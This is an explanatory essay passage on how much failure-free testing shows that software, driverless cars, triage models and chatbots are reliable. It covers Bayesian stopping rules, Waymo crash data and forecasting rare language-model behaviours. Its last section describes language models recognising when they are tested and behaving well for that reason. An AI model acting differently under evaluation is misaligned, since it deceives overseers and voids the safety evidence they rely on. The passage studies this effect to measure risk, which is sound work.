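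Suppose the software fails on demand 1,000 and the developers fix the fault. If they got full credit for the 999 successes, about 3,600 more demands would be enough. The regulator wanted to give no credit and repeat the whole test. Littlewood and Wright show that even this can be too lenient, because an early failure is evidence of poor quality and restarting discards that evidence. Restarting also brings back the problem of repeated looks. Software that fails on average once in 1,000 demands has a 1% chance of passing each attempt, so it has a 63% chance of passing at least once in 100 attempts.

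They instead keep counting all demands and failures. They start from a prior in which every failure probability is equally likely, and calculate the total number of demands needed for each number of failures.

| Failures so far | Total demands for 99% confidence in a failure probability below 1 in 1,000 | Total demands for a 99% chance of no failure in the next 46 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 4,602 |
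| 1 | 6,635 | 9,229 |
| 2 | 8,402 | 13,855 |
| 3 | 10,041 | 18,481 |

According to the middle column, software that fails on demand 1,000 needs 5,635 more demands, while software that fails on demand 4,602 needs only 2,033 more, because the long failure-free run before the failure still counts as evidence.

Littlewood and Wright prefer the requirement in the last column, which concerns what the software will do next. Being 99% sure that the failure probability is below 1 in 1,000 leaves a 1% chance that it is higher, possibly much higher, and the middle column puts no limit on how bad that case could be. For a system that runs continuously, the chance of no failure in the next t₀ hours, after j failures in t hours, is

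[t/(t + t₀)]^(j+1)

Each failure raises the power by one, so one failure roughly doubles the total time needed. Under this requirement, the failure-free run after a failure must always be longer than the one before it.

The calculation doesn't count the fix as an improvement, because nobody knows how much the fault contributed to the failure probability. The contributions of different faults can differ by several orders of magnitude, and removing one that would have shown up once in a million demands hardly makes the software safer. The fix may also introduce a worse fault. Littlewood and Wright admit that their rules don't allow for this, because the rules assume a constant failure probability. The omission matters more for a learned system, because retraining the triage model after a fatal error may change its answers for thousands of patients who have nothing to do with the error.

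### Why testing alone cannot show extreme reliability

The requirements for some systems are far stricter than one failure in 1,000 demands. Civil aircraft must have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flying hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, argue that no feasible test could show that software meets such a requirement. If someone has no prior opinion and sees t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of at least t more is

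t₀/(t₀ + t)

After a period of failure-free operation, a system therefore has a 50% chance of running for the same length of time again without failure. It would need a billion failure-free hours to have a 50% chance of another billion, and a single system would take 114,000 years to accumulate them.

A prior opinion can make up for missing test evidence, but then nearly all the confidence comes from the prior. With one convenient family of priors, failure-free testing adds only its own length to the median time to failure that the observer already believed in. Someone who wants a median of a million hours after 1,000 hours of failure-free testing must have believed in a median of 999,000 hours before the test began.

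Fixing faults during testing doesn't solve this problem. In one command-and-control system, the total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the estimated mean time to failure rose less than fourfold. Frequent faults show up early, and the rest take longer to find because they rarely cause failures. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

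Littlewood and Strigini consider whether other evidence could support a strong enough prior. If all ten systems built with a development method have succeeded, the estimated chance that the next will succeed is 11/12, leaving an 8% chance of failure. A mathematical proof applies to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, which may not match reality. Building several versions and letting them vote helps less than it seems to, because different programmers make mistakes on the same hard inputs. Combining all this evidence helps, but not by several orders of magnitude.

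They advise designing the surroundings so that nobody has to rely on extreme reliability. Under British nuclear guidelines at the time, safety software was never assumed to have a failure probability below 1 in 10,000, and plants had separate safety systems as well. The hospital could have a nurse check the triage model's decisions. If the nurse caught nine in ten of its fatal errors, the model could fail ten times as often for the same risk to patients, and the hospital would need a tenth as much testing. But symptoms that mislead the model may mislead the nurse too, so the hospital would have to measure how many of the model's own errors the nurse catches.

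### Conservative Bayesian inference

Developers do know something about a system before they test it, and the rule of three ignores this. An ordinary Bayesian calculation uses it but requires a complete prior distribution, most of which nobody can justify. With few or no failures in the data, the unjustified part can determine the answer. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, use conservative Bayesian inference instead. The assessor makes only two claims:

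- There is a probability θ that the system already meets an engineering goal ε.
- The failure rate cannot be below some floor, because a tyre can burst however good the software is.

Many priors fit these claims. The method uses the one that gives the lowest confidence in the system after the test.

In their example, the goal is to be a hundred times safer than human drivers, θ is 90%, and the floor is 10⁻¹⁵ deaths per mile. After a test without deaths, the worst prior puts 90% of the probability exactly at the goal and the other 10% just above the human death rate. A car only slightly worse than a human driver is the kind of unacceptable car most likely to produce a clean record. If p is the human rate and n the number of miles, the odds that the car is acceptable are then

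θ/(1 − θ) × e^((p − ε)n)

For 95% confidence, these odds have to reach 19 to 1. They start at 9 to 1, so the test only has to raise them by a factor of 2.1. That takes 69 million miles, about 206 million fewer than the rule of three requires.

| Prior confidence that the car meets the goal | Miles without a death for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
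| 95% | 0 |

So 275 million miles corresponds to a prior confidence of about 50%. The last row shows how heavily the method relies on this prior confidence. A developer who claims 90% when the evidence justifies only 50% will stop about 200 million miles too early, and one who claims 95% doesn't have to test at all.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, describe where such confidence could come from. A car can have a simple safety system, separate from its learned software, that stops it when something goes wrong. Engineers can verify this system by conventional methods and check how many similarly verified systems later turned out to have no dangerous faults. According to the 2019 paper, justifying priors strong enough for the safety levels people want from driverless cars is an unsolved problem.

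By the paper's formula, one death raises the requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. The classical calculation behind the rule of three would require about 435 million. The paper's figure is so high because the worst prior places the good car at the floor of 10⁻¹⁵, where a death would be almost impossible, so a death counts heavily against the car being good. The floor hardly matters before a death, but after one, raising it to 10⁻¹² would cut the requirement to about 920 million miles, so an assessor has to justify the choice of floor.

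### What the records have to contain

The method gives the most cautious answer only for the data that go into it. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines what happens when records lack detail. Its example is a monitor inside a driverless car that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger, but some logs record only that it failed. A hospital's log has the same defect if it records that the model misjudged a patient's urgency but not whether the model's estimate was too high or too low.

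Until a monitor fails, it needs the same number of clean decisions whether or not the assessor takes the type of failure into account. After one failure, the difference can be very large. In one calculation, a monitor that fails after about 900 billion clean decisions needs roughly 10 trillion more to regain the lost confidence if the assessor considers the type of failure. An assessor who ignores it would require about a thousandth as many.

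The requirement can even be infinite. If a good monitor might never miss a danger, then under the worst prior, every good monitor may be one that never does. A single missed danger then shows that this monitor isn't good, and no number of later successes can change that. To avoid this, the assessor needs evidence that even good monitors sometimes make each type of error. When the log doesn't show the types, Salako and Muhammad recommend repeating the calculation for every possible combination of types and using the lowest confidence.

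Even a detailed log may not show whether a decision was right. If the monitor brakes and nobody is hurt, someone has to simulate what would have happened without braking. Likewise, if the hospital escalates a patient who then recovers, it doesn't know whether the escalation was necessary.

A run of clean decisions may also be due to easy conditions. When Salako and Muhammad allowed for some doubt about whether successive decisions are independent, worst-case confidence rose at first as clean decisions accumulated, but eventually fell towards zero. A very long clean record could come from a good monitor or from a long stretch of quiet roads. The failure rates and numbers of decisions in their paper are illustrative, so they don't show how much testing a real monitor needs.

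### Driverless cars on city streets and freeways

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, now has a record about as long as the 275-million-mile test. According to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, the company analysed 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver up to June 2026, in five US metropolitan areas. Its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries (841 fewer) than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries.

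These figures imply about 185 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,026. With so many crashes, chance alone is unlikely to move the reduction outside 79% to 85%. The estimate for human drivers is less certain. Waymo bases it on police reports from the areas where it operates and adds a 32% correction for unreported injuries. Without the correction, the reduction would still be more than 70%. Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* adds that the comparison accounts for location and road type but cannot adjust for some other factors, including time of day, and that the areas have practically no snow. Critics cited in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that the human drivers include people in old cars, so automatic emergency braking may explain part of the difference.

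An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, also found that Waymo crashed less often than human drivers. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, as TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports. Injury crashes were 81% less frequent. These figures are averages, however, and in Austin Waymo's overall crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers.

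The evidence is strong for injuries on these streets but much weaker for deaths. At the national rate, human drivers would have had only about three deaths in 271 million miles, and Waymo says it doesn't yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately. *Data*, an Arizona news report on Waymo's crashes, describes a motorcyclist who hit the back of a Waymo car in September 2025, fell into the road and was killed by another car. The rule of three applies only if that death doesn't count as a failure of the system. The mileage also goes back to 2019, so it combines the records of many versions of the software.

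The analysis leaves out freeways. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo from freeways after several of its cars entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no collisions or injuries (Fortune, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, November 2026). The company then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. It had already paused them in several cities in May to improve how its cars handled freeway construction sites. The November incident illustrates why a fix should not be counted as successful until the system has run for long enough without failure.

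The ban is compatible with the 82% figure because the incidents happened on roads that the analysis excludes and involved a kind of failure that a count of injuries doesn't include. More miles on city streets would reduce the uncertainty about city streets but not about freeway closures, because those miles belong to the wrong acquisition class. California let the city service keep running, which is consistent with this difference in the evidence.

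### The lives lost by waiting

Human drivers continue to kill people while developers collect evidence. Zipper (2026) criticizes the argument, made by supporters of driverless cars, that regulations that delay the cars are in effect killing people.

RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes the best-known estimate, which comes from a model by David Groves and Nidhi Kalra, a co-author of the 275-million-mile calculation. In one scenario, driverless cars go on sale in 2020, when they are 10% safer than the average human driver, and improve until they are about 90% safer in 2035. By 2070 they have saved 1.1 million lives in the United States. If regulators instead wait until 2040 for nearly perfect cars, the total is 580,000. Kalra and Groves compared the two policies in 500 scenarios. Early introduction saved more lives in the long run in all of them,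 and in the near term in most.

This is a strong argument against demanding near-perfection, but it depends on the cars being 10% safer at the start. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, a fleet would have to drive about 51 billion miles to show a 10% lower death rate, which would take a hundred cars more than 2,000 years. The regulator would therefore have to approve the cars without knowing whether they were 10% safer. RAND concedes that there is no accepted way to tell when a car is safer than a human driver. Kalra also warns that a public backlash after one crash could stop the industry and lead to the most deaths of all, and suggests introducing the cars when their safety is somewhere between just better than average and nearly perfect.

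Another reply is that people who share the road with early driverless cars may die so that later road users are safer. Strigini points out that this transfer of risk raises an ethical question. Koopman argues in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* that reducing total deaths is only the starting point for deciding what is safe enough. The model adds up lives over fifty years, so it doesn't account for how the risk is shared.

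Expanding in stages eases the tradeoff between gathering evidence and delaying deployment. A hundred cars driving continuously cover about 22 million miles a year. If they were twice as deadly as human drivers, they would cause about one extra death every four years. The same cars doing all the driving in the United States would cause about 33,000 extra deaths a year. A small fleet can therefore provide evidence with few expected extra deaths, even if the cars turn out to be more dangerous than human drivers.

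Salako and Muhammad mention a policy of this kind, called confidence bootstrapping, in which each failure-free stage justifies a larger one. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, with no other evidence, the next stage has a 90% chance of passing without a failure only if it is at most a ninth as long as all the driving so far. Doubling the fleet's total mileage would take seven such stages. Most developers will want to go faster, and to justify that they need either strong prior evidence or failures mild enough to accept.

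### Language models

A chatbot can answer a billion requests, far more than anyone can test. If 3,000 test requests produce no dangerous answer, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1 in 1,000 on the rate of dangerous answers, which still allows a million of them in a billion requests.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from each test by estimating the probability that a request will produce the harmful behaviour, instead of only checking whether it did so once. A request with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a dangerous answer will usually look safe in a single trial, but the estimated probability shows the risk. They found that the highest probability in a sample rises predictably with the number of requests, which let them forecast risks for up to about a thousand times as many requests as they had tested. The forecast assumes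 that users' requests resemble those in the test, so it can miss the risk from a kind of request that nobody thought to include.

Language models can also behave differently because they recognise a test. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), reports more signs that the model knew when it was being tested. Suppose a model recognises 2,700 of 3,000 test requests and behaves well on those for that reason. Only the other 300 are evidence about normal use, so the upper bound on the failure rate is 1% instead of 0.1%. If the developer can't tell which tests the model recognised, it can't calculate the bound, and running more tests of the same kind won't help. Records of real use largely avoid this problem, but the developer can collect them only after release.
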